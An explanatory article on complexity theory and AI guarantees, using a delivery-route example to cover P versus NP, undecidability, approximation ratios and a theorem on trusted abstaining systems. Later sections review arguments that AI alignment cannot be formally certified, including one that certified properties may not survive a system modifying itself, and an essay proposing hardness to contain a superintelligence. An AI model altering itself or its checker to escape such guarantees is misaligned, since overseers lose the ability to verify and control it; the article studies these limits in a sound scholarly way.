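# Can any technology guarantee that AI systems find good enough solutions to hard problems?

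## What would it mean to guarantee that an AI system finds good enough solutions?

In computer science, a *guarantee* is a statement about a system's results that follows from stated assumptions, either with certainty or with a stated probability. Some ordinary software has very strong guarantees. A correct sorting program, for example, puts any list in order. Systems that learn their methods from data rarely have guarantees this strong. Some writers argue that no technology can make an AI system always find a good enough solution to a hard problem. Others answer that the theorems behind this claim concern worst cases and have little bearing on useful systems. Much of the disagreement depends on what "always", "hard" and "good enough" mean, and computer scientists have fairly exact terms for all three.

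### A delivery route

Suppose a van must leave a depot, visit 40 addresses and return, and the driver's shift allows 120 kilometres. The *problem* is the general task of planning delivery routes. These 40 addresses and the distances between them are one *instance* of it. An *acceptable solution* meets a quality threshold that someone sets in advance. In this instance, it is any round trip of at most 120 kilometres that reaches every address. A route of 118 kilometres is acceptable even if the best possible route is 97 kilometres.

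To find a route, a program has to *search*, which means building candidate routes, comparing them, and keeping or altering the better ones. A conventional route planner uses a search method that a person wrote and can analyse. A *learned solver*, such as a language model working as an agent or a game program guided by a neural network, searches by methods it acquired in training. In practice the two mix, since a language model can pass the 40 addresses to a conventional planner and return the result.

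A *checker* is a procedure that accepts or rejects a proposed solution. For the van, a few lines of code can confirm that every address appears on the route, add up the 41 distances, and compare the total with 120. The checker works the same way however the route was found.

Checking becomes harder if the dispatcher asks for a route at most 5% longer than the shortest one possible, because nobody may know how long the shortest route is. The solver then has to supply a *certificate* along with the route, which is extra data that lets a simple checker confirm the solution's quality. For example, a route of 100 kilometres would pass if it came with a proof that no route through these addresses is shorter than 96 kilometres.

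### Polynomial and exponential growth

The simplest search tries every order of visits. There are 3,628,800 possible orders for 10 addresses, about 1.3 trillion for 15, and about 8 × 10⁴⁷ for 40. Better methods skip most of these orders, but the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow notes in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that the best known exact methods still take roughly 2ⁿ steps for n addresses.

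A method runs in *polynomial* time if its number of steps stays below some fixed power of the instance's size n, such as n² or n³. It takes *exponential* time if n appears in the exponent, as in 2ⁿ. Doubling n multiplies n³ by eight, whereas adding just one address doubles 2ⁿ. The table gives running times on a machine that performs a billion steps a second, ignoring smaller factors.

| Addresses (n) | n³ steps | 2ⁿ steps | Every order (n! steps) |
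|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 microsecond | 1 microsecond | 4 milliseconds |
| 20 | 8 microseconds | 1 millisecond | 77 years |
| 40 | 64 microseconds | 18 minutes | 3 × 10³¹ years |
| 100 | 1 millisecond | 40 trillion years | 3 × 10¹⁴¹ years |

This is why theorists treat "polynomial time" as a rough stand-in for "feasible", even though a method that needs n¹⁰⁰ steps runs in polynomial time and is far too slow to use.

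### P, NP and NP-hard

Complexity theory, the study of how much time and memory problems require, deals mostly with yes-or-no questions. The van's question becomes whether there is a round trip through these addresses of at most 120 kilometres. *P* is the class of yes-or-no problems that some program answers correctly in polynomial time on every instance. *NP* is the class for which a program can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. The route question is in NP because a program can quickly check a proposed route, and a route of 118 kilometres, for example, proves that the answer is yes. A "no" answer has no such obvious short proof. Every problem in P is also in NP. The P versus NP question is whether every problem in NP is also in P.

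In *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 2026), Fortnow gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. Anyone can check a proposed group by looking up its 44,850 pairs. But nobody knows a way to find such a group that is much faster than trying every set of 300, even with access to the whole friendship network.

A problem is *NP-hard* if it is at least as hard as every problem in NP, meaning that a program can translate any instance of any NP problem into an instance of it in polynomial time. A polynomial-time method for one NP-hard problem would therefore give one for every problem in NP. Stephen Cook and Leonid Levin independently showed in the early 1970s that some problems, now called NP-complete, are both in NP and NP-hard, as Fortune's *Artificial intelligence can't solve all problems, computer scientist says* (2023)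 recounts. Tens of thousands of NP-complete problems are now known, including the route question and the friendship question, and either all of them can be solved in polynomial time or none can.

NP-hard problems do not by definition need exponential time, though popular accounts often say they do. In October 2026, OpenAI disproved the exponential-time hypothesis, which held that 3-SAT, a standard NP-complete problem about satisfying a logical formula with n variables, needs at least 2^(cn) steps for some fixed c above zero. Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) followed with a second proof. The exponent in OpenAI's running time grows like n · log log n / √(log n), slightly slower than n. The running time still grows far faster than any polynomial, and 3-SAT remains NP-hard. The result gives nothing new for the travelling salesman problem, the textbook name for route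 planning, because translating routes into 3-SAT increases the number of variables too much.

P versus NP was still open in late November 2026. AI systems had proved an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP, but Fortnow explained on 24 November, in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), that the proof does not carry over to P versus NP because it concerns computations made only of additions and multiplications, which could be much weaker than ordinary programs. A public project had by then set 117 AI agents to work on P versus NP. Maier (2026), in *117 Agents, 457 Checked Lemmas and No Answer Yet*, found no sign that they had brought an answer closer.

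Most specialists expect that P and NP differ. Bill Gasarch, who writes the blog Computational Complexity with Fortnow, gives two reasons in its post *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026). The first is that many people have tried and failed to find fast methods for NP-complete problems. The second is that a fast method for any one of them would give fast methods for every problem in NP. Gasarch finds the second reason more compelling and calls neither a proof. What happened to the exponential-time hypothesis, on which researchers had built many other hardness results, is a reason to distinguish what researchers believe from what they have proved. Many of the limits in this subject therefore have the form "if P and NP differ, then no polynomial-time method can do this on every instance".

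### Soundness and completeness

A route planner can fail by returning a route that is too long, or by returning nothing when a good route exists. *Soundness* means that every solution the system returns is acceptable. *Completeness* means that the system always returns an acceptable solution when one exists.

Neither property implies the other. A program that always finds the shortest route and releases it without checking the 120-kilometre limit is complete, because the shortest route is acceptable whenever any acceptable route exists. It is not sound, because it releases the shortest route even when that route is 131 kilometres long. A program that draws one route at random and releases it only if the checker accepts it is sound but not complete, because it will almost never produce anything.

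*Abstention* is declining to answer instead of releasing a solution that may be wrong. It makes soundness easy to achieve, because a system that abstains on every instance never releases a wrong route, but such a system is useless. Technical papers sometimes give soundness a more flattering name. *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning*, by Panigrahy and Sharan, defines an accurate system as one that never makes a false claim when it is able to abstain. A dispatcher who knows only that a planner is accurate in this sense can't tell how often it will provide a route.

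Soundness is already achievable for the van. A short checker placed after the planner can block every route over 120 kilometres, however unreliable the planner is, provided the distances are right and the limit captures what the dispatcher wanted. Completeness is much harder to guarantee because the search itself has to succeed, and NP-hardness concerns the difficulty of that search.

### One claim, several readings

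The claim "No technology can make an AI system always find a sufficiently good solution to a hard problem" leaves several things unspecified, and whether it is true depends on each of them.

"Always" may mean on every instance or only on typical ones. *Worst-case* performance is performance on the least favourable instance. *Average-case* performance is an average over instances drawn from a stated distribution, such as last year's delivery days in one city. NP-hardness concerns the worst case. If P and NP differ, every polynomial-time route planner fails on some instances, but delivery firms may never encounter them. An average-case guarantee may not hold under *distribution shift*, when the instances a system is used on differ from those it was trained or tested on. For example, a planner with an excellent record in a grid of suburban streets may do badly in an old town full of one-way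 lanes.

The guarantee may also hold with certainty or with a stated probability, and "90% reliable" can mean two things. If a planner makes random choices and succeeds nine times in ten on each instance, the dispatcher can run it five times and check the results, and all five runs will fail in only one case in 100,000. A planner without randomness that succeeds on nine instances out of ten will fail on the tenth however many times it is run.

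Time also matters, because a system with unlimited time could try every order of stops and find an acceptable route whenever one exists. Routing is hard only because that search can take too long. Finally, the guarantee may cover every problem or only one named class, such as routes with at most 40 stops.

No program can answer every precisely stated yes-or-no question correctly, even with unlimited time, because some problems are undecidable, meaning that every program fails on some of their instances. This version of the claim holds whether or not P equals NP.

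Technology can sometimes guarantee a good enough delivery route in reasonable time. In 1976 Nicos Christofides and Anatoliy Serdyukov independently found a polynomial-time method whose route is never more than 1.5 times as long as the shortest, as Gasarch recalls in *When is it plausible that a result is optimal?* (Computational Complexity, 2026). The guarantee holds whenever the distances obey the triangle rule, which means that a detour through a third address is never shorter than going direct. The figure 1.5 is an *approximation ratio*, the guaranteed limit, over all instances, on the value of the solution found divided by the value of the best solution. Whether this guarantee is good enough depends on the threshold. If the shortest route is 97 kilometres, the method guarantees a route of at most 145.5 kilometres, which is not enough for a driver limited to 120.

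Nobody has settled the versions that lie between these. In *A Conjecture on a Fundamental Trade-Off between Certainty and Scope*, the philosopher Luciano Floridi (2025) proposes that no sufficiently expressive AI system can combine provable certainty with very broad scope. Floridi defines a system's certainty, C, as 1 minus its highest probability of error on any single input. Its scope, S, is the combined Kolmogorov complexity of its possible inputs and outputs, meaning the length of the shortest programs that generate them. He conjectures that C · S never exceeds some universal constant.

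Floridi's definition of certainty is about as strict as a worst-case reading can be. A deterministic system that errs on one input in a billion has C = 0, the same score as a system that is always wrong. The measure of scope is more doubtful, because a very broad set, such as "all texts of up to a million characters", can have a very short description. Floridi leaves the conjecture open and suspects it may be an empirical regularity rather than a theorem.

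### Who makes the claim and who resists it

Public statements of the claim differ in which of these readings they use. *Making Machine Learning Safe for the World* (Carchidi, 2026), a report from the New Lines Institute, a foreign-policy think tank in Washington, covers machine learning in settings where failures cause harm. It says that complex machine-learning models "do not provide guarantees on their performance". For Carchidi, a guarantee requires both accuracy and consistency, where consistency means that the same input always yields the same output. This is stricter than the dispatcher needs, because a planner that returned a different route every morning would fail the consistency test but still do its job if every route was under 120 kilometres.

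Carchidi is criticising learned systems as they now stand. In the report, Carchidi asks the US government for $1.5 billion over five years for neuro-symbolic AI, which joins neural networks to explicit logical rules, so Carchidi evidently thinks that some technology could do better. An earlier essay by Carchidi, *Performance (Not) Guaranteed*, compares o1-preview, an OpenAI reasoning model from 2024, with Fast Downward, a conventional planning program. On a set of block-stacking puzzles, Fast Downward scored perfectly in a fraction of the time, while o1-preview's score fell sharply as the puzzles grew. The model is old now, and a perfect test score is not a guarantee. But people can also analyse Fast Downward's search method, and any guarantee has to come from that analysis.

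*Many Common Problems are NP-Hard, and Why that Matters for AI*, a forum essay, argues more broadly that some ordinary problems will resist efficient solution however capable AI becomes. Its examples are scheduling a meeting for a dozen people, seating wedding guests, and packing a suitcase under a weight limit. The essay acknowledges that a good enough answer can often be found quickly, but adds that the work can grow exponentially as the bar for "good enough" rises. It repeatedly equates NP-hard with exponential time, which is the mistake described above. The point about rising thresholds still holds once that mistake is corrected, though how much it matters depends on the problem.

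Pebblebed's *"Intelligence" is not a technical term. Hardness is*, a 2025 essay on an investment firm's site, applies the idea to superintelligence. It argues that hard problems would limit any program, "no matter how smart", and could even be used to contain one. The essay concedes that P versus NP is open, but it does not consider whether a powerful system would need to solve the worst instances.

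In *Complexity no Bar to AI*, the writer Gwern argues against inferring from complexity theory that AI will never greatly outperform humans. Gwern points out that the hardness proofs generally concern methods that are fully general, deterministic and exactly optimal in the worst case, and a practical system can give up any of these. It can use randomness, specialise in the instances it meets, accept an approximate answer, or change the problem, as a warehouse does when it paints lines on the floor for its robots. The forum post *10 quick takes about AGI* claims that complexity theory has no practical bearing on the limits of AI. A theorem about growth as n increases does not by itself settle what happens at 40 addresses, but the claim is too strong for anyone who wants a guarantee covering every instance. Fortnow firmly believes that P and NP differ, but allows that solvers and neural networks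 could still work well on the problems people care about.

Gwern's argument and Carchidi's can both be correct, because a system may plan far better than any human and still come with no guarantee. The forum essay's author ended up close to this position, agreeing with most of Gwern's reply and describing complexity as "a soft limit in some circumstances".

In the comments under that essay, one reader objected that a language model doesn't need to work through a packing problem in words, since it can call a conventional optimiser and accept a slightly imperfect answer. The author replied that preparing the spreadsheet is sometimes the hard part, because someone has to say what each item is worth before any solver can run. Judging whether a solution is acceptable also requires a threshold, and for a suitcase or a wedding nobody may have written one down.

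## Are there problems that no machine can always answer?

There are problems that no program can solve in every case, and the proofs don't depend on any assumption about P and NP. The best known is the *halting problem*, which is to decide whether a given program will eventually stop on a given input or run for ever. Alan Turing proved in the mid-1930s that no program can do this correctly in every case.

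### Turing's argument

Suppose a program H could do it. Given any program P and input x, H would always finish and correctly output either "stops" or "runs for ever". A contradiction follows in four steps.

1. Write a new program, D, whose input is the text of some program P.
2. D first uses H to find out whether P stops when P receives its own text as input.
3. If H outputs "stops", D enters an endless loop. If H outputs "runs for ever", D stops.
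4. Now run D on its own text. If H outputs "stops" for this case, D loops for ever. If H outputs "runs for ever", D stops. H is wrong either way.

Anyone who had H could write D in a few lines, so H cannot exist. The argument does not depend on how H works, so it applies to a trained neural network as well as hand-written code. Zhang (2026) points out in *What AI Cannot Solve* that more computing power cannot remove the contradiction.

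H had to finish and be right every time. Dropping either requirement makes the task easy. A program that runs P and reports when it stops is never wrong, but it gives no answer if P runs forever. A program that runs P for a million steps and then abstains always finishes and is never wrong, but it abstains whenever P takes longer. Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, compares the problem to waiting for a kettle, which can confirm that it boils but not that it never will.

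One of Pérez-Acle's examples shows how hard H's task would be. A short program can go through the even numbers from 4 upwards and stop at the first one that is not the sum of two primes. It stops only if Goldbach's conjecture, an open problem since the eighteenth century, is false. Computer searches have found no counterexample below 4 × 10¹⁸, but there could be a larger one. H would settle the conjecture by determining whether the program stops.

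Some undecidable problems aren't about programs. Hilbert's tenth problem is to decide whether any given polynomial equation, such as x³ + y³ + z³ = 42, has a solution in integers. In 1970, Yuri Matiyasevich completed a proof that for every program there is an equation of this kind that has a solution exactly when the program stops. So no program can decide every such equation.

A program can still try all combinations of integers in order of size and release the first one that works. This search is sound and also complete, because it eventually reaches a solution whenever one exists. But no general rule can determine when the program should give up. If a rule could calculate from any equation how long the search might need, searching for that long would solve the halting problem.

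### Rice's theorem and Gödel's theorem

In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice extended Turing's result to almost every question about what programs do. *Rice's theorem* covers any property that depends only on which outputs a program gives for which inputs, as long as some programs have the property and others lack it. No program can always decide correctly whether a given program has such a property. The theorem doesn't cover questions about a program's text. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) gives the example of whether a machine's description has at most 100 states, which a program can settle by counting.

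The completeness of a route planner is a property of its behaviour, so Rice's theorem applies to it. Suppose a program R could read any planner and decide whether it always returns an acceptable route when one exists. The slow planner that tries every order of stops is complete. Suppose we change it so that it first runs a program P on input x and ignores the result. If P stops on x, the new planner is still complete. If P runs forever, the new planner never returns a route. We could therefore use R to tell whether P stops on x, which no program can do for every P and x. So no general procedure can tell whether an arbitrary planner has the guarantee that the dispatcher wants.

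Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem of 1931 is about proofs. It concerns systems of axioms that a program could list mechanically and that can express basic arithmetic. If such a system is consistent, meaning that it never proves both a statement and its opposite, then there are statements that it can neither prove nor disprove. (The theorem in this form includes an improvement that J. Barkley Rosser made in 1936.)

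Turing's result shows why. Suppose a proof system proved only true statements and could settle, for every program and input, whether the program stops. A computer could then list all possible proofs until it came to the one that settles a given case. That would solve the halting problem, which Turing proved impossible, so any proof system that proves only truths leaves some cases open. Stronger axioms may settle a particular case, but the stronger system leaves other cases open. Gödel also proved that a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency.

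### Solvable problems that need exponential time

There are also unconditional limits on the problems that programs can solve. *On the computational complexity of algorithms* (Hartmanis and Stearns, 1965) proved the first *time hierarchy theorem*, which shows that programs can solve more problems if they have sufficiently more time. The textbook chapter *Modeling running time* gives a version in which, for every whole number k, a program can solve some problems in about nᵏ⁺¹ steps that no program can solve in about nᵏ. Similarly, some problems can be solved in exponential time but not in polynomial time.

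The proof adds a time limit to Turing's argument. The question is now whether a program stops within T steps, and running the program for T steps always gives the answer. Suppose a checker C always answered correctly in far fewer steps. Someone could then write a program that runs C on its own text with the limit T and does the opposite of what C predicts. If C outputs "stops in time", the program keeps running beyond T steps, and if C outputs "does not stop in time", the program stops immediately. Because C finishes well before the limit, the program has time to do this, so C is wrong in both cases. A checker that is always right must therefore spend about T steps on some program. Each digit added to T multiplies the running time by about ten, so the time grows exponentially with the length of the question.

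Pérez-Acle tested this on eight checkers that judged whether a program would perform a forbidden operation within a limit of 8 to 1,024 steps. He gave each checker a program written to contradict it. The checker that ran the program for the full limit was right every time. The other seven were always wrong, including one that ran the program for half the limit and one that searched the program's text for the forbidden instruction.

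Board games provide less artificial examples. In 1981 Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein proved that chess on an n × n board is EXPTIME-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems that programs can solve in exponential time. J. M. Robson proved the same for Go in 1983. The time hierarchy theorem then implies that no polynomial-time program can always tell which player can force a win, whether or not P equals NP.

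A board game can be this hard because a small position can represent a very long computation. Suppose two players disagree about whether a program stops within 2ⁿ steps. The first player says it does, which amounts to a claim about one memory cell at the last step. To defend the claim, this player must state what the neighbouring cells held one step earlier. The second player challenges one of those statements, the first defends it in the same way, and they work back to the input, which both can see. If the program stops in time, the first player can win by telling the truth. Otherwise, every defence includes a false statement, and the second player can win by challenging a false one each time until they reach one that the input contradicts. The position records only a step, a cell and a few symbols, which takes roughly n digits, but finding the winner means working out what the program does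 over 2ⁿ steps.

*Fundamentals of Computing* (2020), Leonid Levin's lecture notes, uses a *Halting Game* to prove that Linear Chess needs exponential time. Linear Chess is played on a row of squares, with one side's pieces on the left and the other's on the right. Pieces fight only where the two sides meet, and a table of rules limits what may replace the loser.

The results for real games hold only under certain conditions, according to *Playing Games with Algorithms*, a survey by Erik Demaine and Robert Hearn. The chess theorem concerns arbitrary positions in which each side has one king and the numbers of most other pieces grow with the board. It leaves out the fifty-move rule. Robson's proof depends on the Japanese version of the *ko* rule, which stops players from endlessly recapturing the same stones. The survey gives only weaker bounds for rules that ban repeating any earlier board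 position, as in the United States and New Zealand. *Go Complexities* also stresses that the complexity depends on the variant.

Neither theorem applies to the boards that people play on, because those boards have a fixed size. A chess program can also beat every human without computing how every position would end under perfect play.

### The theorem of Panigrahy and Sharan

Panigrahy and Sharan apply an argument like Turing's to AI systems that may abstain, in a paper for FORC 2026, a conference on responsible computing. Their theorem combines accuracy with two other definitions. As before, an accurate system never answers wrongly but may abstain.

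- A group of people *trust* a system if they all assume that it is accurate. They may base this on a proof, on its record, or on both, and they may be mistaken.
- A system is *human-level* at a task if it has some chance above zero of solving every instance for which a human has a provably correct solution.

The theorem states that an accurate system that people trust cannot be human-level. The first task they consider is judging whether programs are *well-behaved*, which here means that they stop on every input. Let A be the AI system, and let G be this program:

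```
program G:
    if A's output for G is "well-behaved":
        loop for ever
    otherwise:
        stop
```

If A outputs "well-behaved", G loops forever, so the answer is false. If A outputs "not well-behaved", G stops, so that answer is false too. An accurate A must therefore abstain, in which case G stops and so is well-behaved.

People who trust A can accept this as a proof because they already assume that A is accurate. A cannot give the same answer, however well it reasons, because G would make that answer false. People can therefore settle an instance that A cannot, which is enough to show that A is not human-level.

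This short version assumes that A makes no random choices and always finishes. The general proof avoids both assumptions by having G examine a record of one of A's runs instead of running A. G takes a program P and a supposed record T of A judging P. If T is a valid record that ends in "well-behaved", G runs P on the pair (P, T) and returns the result with "Not" in front. Otherwise G returns 0. If any run of A ended in "well-behaved" for G itself, then G, given its own text and the record of that run, would have to return its own output with "Not" in front, which is impossible. A therefore has no chance of giving the right answer, even if it makes random choices.

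Panigrahy and Sharan prove similar results for planning. In one version, for any system that always finishes, there is a planning instance with a workable plan that the system cannot find but people who trust the system can. They also relax accuracy to *calibration*, which requires the system's stated probabilities to be within 0.25 of the true ones. For every calibrated system that always finishes, some program stops with probability at least 0.99, yet the system always abstains on it.

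The theorem resembles an older argument that human minds are not machines. John Lucas in 1961 and Roger Penrose in 1989 argued that people can see the truth of statements that a formal system cannot prove, and so have insights no machine can have. A standard objection, which goes back to Turing, is that people cannot be certain their own reasoning is sound. Panigrahy and Sharan's proof does not require that certainty, because people assume only that one particular system is accurate, and the conclusion concerns only that system.

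Their result also gives humans no general advantage. A second AI system that assumed A was accurate could write the same proof about G, since G does not consult the second system. A person could not correctly judge a program that asked for their verdict and then did the opposite. Developers could train a new version of A to recognise G, but, as Panigrahy and Sharan note, there would then be another such program that the new version could not judge. The people's proof also fails if A is inaccurate, because A might then output "well-behaved" and send G into its loop.

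The definition of human-level is also very demanding, since a system that outperformed people on every program except G would not meet it. Panigrahy and Sharan accept that their result concerns the worst case and that such a system could still solve a vast number of interesting instances. They also speculate that programs that query an AI system about themselves may become less far-fetched as AI systems become more general.

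### What the theorems leave possible

None of these theorems makes a particular instance unsolvable. For any single program and input, either a program that always prints "stops" or one that always prints "runs for ever" gives the right answer about halting. Turing's theorem rules out any single method that works on every instance. Someone still has to find out which of the two programs is right, and Gödel's theorem means that no fixed set of axioms will be enough to do this every time.

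Limiting a program's memory also removes undecidability. A program with m bits of memory can be in at most 2ᵐ states, and once it returns to an earlier state it will repeat for ever. Running it for 2ᵐ steps therefore settles whether it stops. This is little help in practice, because 300 bits allow more states than there are atoms in the observable universe. Pérez-Acle proves that a checker that is always right about such programs needs time on the order of 2ᵐ in the worst case.

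Engineers get further by limiting which programs they accept. The eBPF verifier in the Linux operating system admits small extension programs only if it can prove them safe, and it rejects the rest, including some safe ones. Pérez-Acle proves that every sound certifier in an unrestricted programming language fails to certify some safe programs, and gives a recipe for constructing one. The program searches for its own certificate and misbehaves only if it finds one. For four simple certifiers of 64 to 409 characters, this program was only about 940 characters longer than the certifier.

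A programmer can also design a program so that its properties are easy to prove. For example, if every loop has a fixed maximum number of rounds, the program obviously stops. Christofides and Serdyukov proved a guarantee for their own route planner without needing a way to analyse all route planners.

Pérez-Acle also tested 2.2 million random programs of 4 to 24 instructions, and about 1.6% performed a forbidden operation. Among the longest programs, a test that checked only the first eight steps missed 30.2% of those that did, a 16-step test missed 2.9%, and a 128-step test missed none. Random strings of instructions are a poor model of software that people or AI systems write, so these rates may not apply to it. But they show that hard cases can be very rare when nobody constructs them on purpose.

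### From Rice's theorem to AI systems

*No Certificate for Alignment* (Agarwal, 2026) uses Rice's theorem to argue that nobody can formally certify that AI systems are aligned, meaning that they behave as a stated objective requires, over unlimited inputs. Agarwal concludes that no verifier can combine three properties: it never certifies a misaligned system, it never rejects an aligned one, and it runs in polynomial time.

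Agarwal's use of Rice's theorem is correct for a verifier that must judge every system in a class of systems that can run any program. Agarwal defines alignment by behaviour alone and gives one system that is aligned and one that is not, which is all the theorem requires. No such verifier can exist, even with unlimited time.

But the essay's opening question is whether anyone could know that "an AI system" is aligned, and Rice's theorem does not answer that question for any single system. Agarwal contrasts alignment with sorting, where a proof can show that a program puts every list in order. Rice's theorem applies to sorting too, because no program can decide, for every program, whether it sorts correctly, yet people still prove that particular sorting programs are correct. If alignment is harder to certify than sorting, the reason must be something other than Rice's theorem, perhaps the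 size of learned systems or the difficulty of stating the objective.

Agarwal also acknowledges that deployed language models, which have fixed context windows and finite numerical precision, are not powerful enough for Rice's theorem to apply. For these models, Agarwal relies instead on the NP-hardness of verifying neural networks. This is a worst-case limit, and it rules out fast verifiers only if P and NP differ.

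A second theorem in the essay is meant to close this gap. It states that a fast verifier can test only finitely many inputs, so an aligned and a misaligned system may look identical to it. That is true of a verifier that sees only a system's answers, but Agarwal's own definition gives the verifier the system itself. In the essay's running example, a system outputs 1 whenever its input exceeds a stored number θ, and it counts as aligned if θ is at most 0.05. No finite set of test inputs can settle this for every θ, but a verifier that can read θ only has to compare it with 0.05.

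Gumbau Mezquita makes the stronger claim that any system general enough to count as artificial general intelligence cannot be certified, because of that generality. In 2025 Melo and colleagues had proposed avoiding undecidability by building AI systems that always halt within finite limits. Gumbau Mezquita replies that this approach can certify only one fixed system at a time, and that no algorithm can tell in general whether a certified property will survive when a system modifies itself. This is a fair objection to a universal method, but it does not show that every general system lacks provable properties. Even if the van's planner could run any program and rewrote itself every night, the checker's guarantee would hold as long as the planner could not alter the checker. That guarantee depends on having a requirement as easy to state and test as a distance limit, and nobody has yet reduced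 alignment to such a requirement.

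## Does accepting an approximate solution remove the difficulty?

Accepting an approximate solution removes the difficulty for some NP-hard problems and makes no difference for others. For many, a fast program can guarantee solutions within a particular approximation ratio, but guaranteeing a better ratio is NP-hard. Mathematicians know several of these ratios exactly, some only since 2026.

An approximation guarantee is useful only if there is slack between the best solution and the threshold for an acceptable one. The method of Christofides and Serdyukov returns a route at most 1.5 times as long as the shortest, so it always meets a 120-kilometre limit when the shortest route is 80 kilometres or less. If the shortest route is 119 kilometres, an acceptable route exists but the method may miss it. A planner that found an acceptable route whenever one exists, for any limit, would also determine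 whether one exists, which is an NP-hard problem. Whether accepting an approximate solution helps therefore depends on how much slack a fast method needs for the problem in question.

### MAX-3SAT and the ratio 7/8

A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses. Each clause here has three different variables and holds if at least one of them has the value the clause specifies, as in "x is true, or y is false, or z is true". The 3-SAT problem is to decide whether some setting of the variables makes every clause hold. In *MAX-3SAT*, the goal is to find a setting that makes as many clauses hold as possible.

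Suppose a program sets every variable by tossing a coin. A clause fails only if all three of its variables come out wrong, which has probability 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/8. Each clause therefore holds with probability 7/8, and in a formula with m clauses, 7m/8 hold on average. Clauses can share variables without changing this average, because averages add even when events depend on one another. Some setting must do at least as well as the average, so every formula of this kind has a setting that satisfies at least 7/8 of its clauses.

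A program can find such a setting without any luck by fixing the variables one at a time. Take these four clauses:

1. x or y or z
2. x or y or not z
3. x or not y or w
4. not x or y or w

Setting the variables by coin toss would satisfy 3.5 of the four clauses on average. If x is true, clauses 1 to 3 hold and clause 4 holds with probability 3/4, so the average rises to 3.75. If x is false, clause 4 holds and the others each hold with probability 3/4, so the average falls to 3.25. The program therefore makes x true, then does the same calculation for y. Making y true satisfies clause 4, so all four clauses hold.

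The average number of satisfied clauses before each choice is the mean of the averages after the two options, so taking the better option never lowers it. Once every variable has a value, nothing is left to chance, and the average is the actual number of satisfied clauses. The program therefore satisfies at least 7/8 of the clauses on every instance, in polynomial time. For a maximisation problem like this one, the approximation ratio is at most 1, and here it is 7/8.

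For some formulas, no setting satisfies more than 7/8 of the clauses. With three variables there are eight possible clauses, and every setting violates exactly one of them, so a formula containing all eight has this limit. Johan Håstad proved in 1997 that, for every ε above zero, it is NP-hard to find a setting that satisfies a fraction 7/8 + ε of the clauses, even in formulas where all of them can hold together. So a simple program can guarantee 875 clauses in every 1,000, but if P and NP differ, no polynomial-time program can guarantee 880, even for these formulas.

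### How mathematicians prove that an approximation is hard

Ordinary NP-hardness proofs give little information about approximation. A typical translation turns a "no" instance into a formula in which every setting of the variables violates at least one clause. That may be only one clause in a million, and an approximate method could easily miss a single violation.

The PCP theorem, from the early 1990s, gives a way to translate any 3-SAT formula into another 3-SAT formula. If some setting of the variables satisfies every clause of the original, then some setting satisfies every clause of the new formula. Otherwise, every setting violates at least a fixed fraction of the new clauses. A program that could approximate the maximum number of satisfiable clauses closely enough could tell these two cases apart and so solve 3-SAT exactly.

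Håstad obtained the exact ratio from equations such as x + y + z = 1, where each variable is 0 or 1 and only whether the sum is odd or even counts. If some setting satisfies every equation, the elimination method taught in school algebra finds it quickly, but the method fails when a few equations are wrong. Setting the variables by coin toss satisfies half the equations on average. Håstad proved that, for any small ε, it is NP-hard to distinguish a list in which a fraction 1 − ε of the equations can be satisfied at once from a list in which at most 1/2 + ε can.

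Each equation translates into four clauses, each of which excludes one of the four wrong combinations of values. A setting of the variables satisfies all four clauses if it satisfies the equation, and three if it doesn't. If half the equations hold, then 7/8 of the clauses hold (1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 3/4 = 7/8). Håstad used a further argument for formulas in which every clause can hold.

The difficulty can depend sharply on the details. A perfect solution to these equations is easy to find when one exists, but when 1% of the data is wrong, finding even a much less accurate solution is NP-hard.

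### Packing a suitcase and touring the plane

In the *knapsack problem*, each item has a weight and a value, and the aim is to pack as much value as possible without exceeding a weight limit. The problem is NP-hard, but a program can get as close to the best packing as anyone likes.

The program builds a table, one item at a time, that lists the lightest set of items for each total value. The table has a row for every possible total, so it becomes too long when the values have many digits. Rounding the values shortens it. Suppose there are n items, each light enough to fit on its own, and the most valuable is worth V. The program rounds every value down to a multiple of εV/n. Each item loses less than εV/n, so a packing loses less than εV. The best packing is worth at least V, so the program's packing is worth at least a fraction 1 − ε of the best. The program never rounds the weights, so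 its packing always stays within the weight limit.

The rounded table has at most about n²/ε rows, and filling it takes about n³/ε steps. With 100 items and an error of 1%, that is 100 million steps, which take a tenth of a second at a billion steps a second. An error of 0.1% takes one second. For suitcase packing, then, the work grows only in proportion to 1/ε. The forum essay that gave this problem as an example of lasting difficulty warned that the work can grow exponentially as the bar for "good enough" rises, but here that happens only if someone insists on the exact optimum, because ε must then be less than 1 divided by the total value.

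In 1996, Sanjeev Arora and Joseph Mitchell independently found similar schemes for routes between points in a plane, with straight-line distances. For any fixed ε above zero, these schemes find in polynomial time a route at most 1 + ε times as long as the shortest. Arora's method divides the map into squares and each square into four smaller ones, and lets the route cross the edge of a square only at evenly spaced points. This rule lengthens the route only slightly, and it lets the program solve the squares separately and join the results.

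For this problem, higher accuracy takes much more computing time. A 2021 method by Sándor Kisfaludi-Bak, Jesper Nederlof and Karol Węgrzycki takes about 2^(c/ε) · n log n steps, where ε is the permitted error and c is a constant. Halving ε therefore squares the first factor. The essay's warning is correct here, although for any fixed accuracy the time grows only slightly faster than n.

### When no constant ratio is possible

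In the travelling salesman problem, a traveller must visit every city exactly once and return home as cheaply as possible. The general version allows any numbers as distances, such as air fares, where a direct flight can cost more than two flights through a third city. If P and NP differ, no polynomial-time program can guarantee a total fare within 10 times the lowest, or within any other constant factor.

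The proof uses the *Hamiltonian cycle problem*, which is NP-complete. The problem is to decide whether a network has a round trip that visits every place exactly once, using only the network's links. Take a network of 40 places, and suppose a fast program could always come within a factor of 10.

1. Set a fare of 1 between any two places that have a link, and a fare of 401 between any two that don't.
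2. If the network has such a round trip, the cheapest tour costs 40, so the program must return a tour that costs at most 400.
3. If it has none, every tour includes at least one fare of 401 and costs at least 39 + 401 = 440.
4. The program's answer therefore shows which case applies.

For n places and a factor r, the higher fare is rn + 1. By the same argument, a fast program that always found a route within a factor of r of the cheapest would solve an NP-complete problem in polynomial time.

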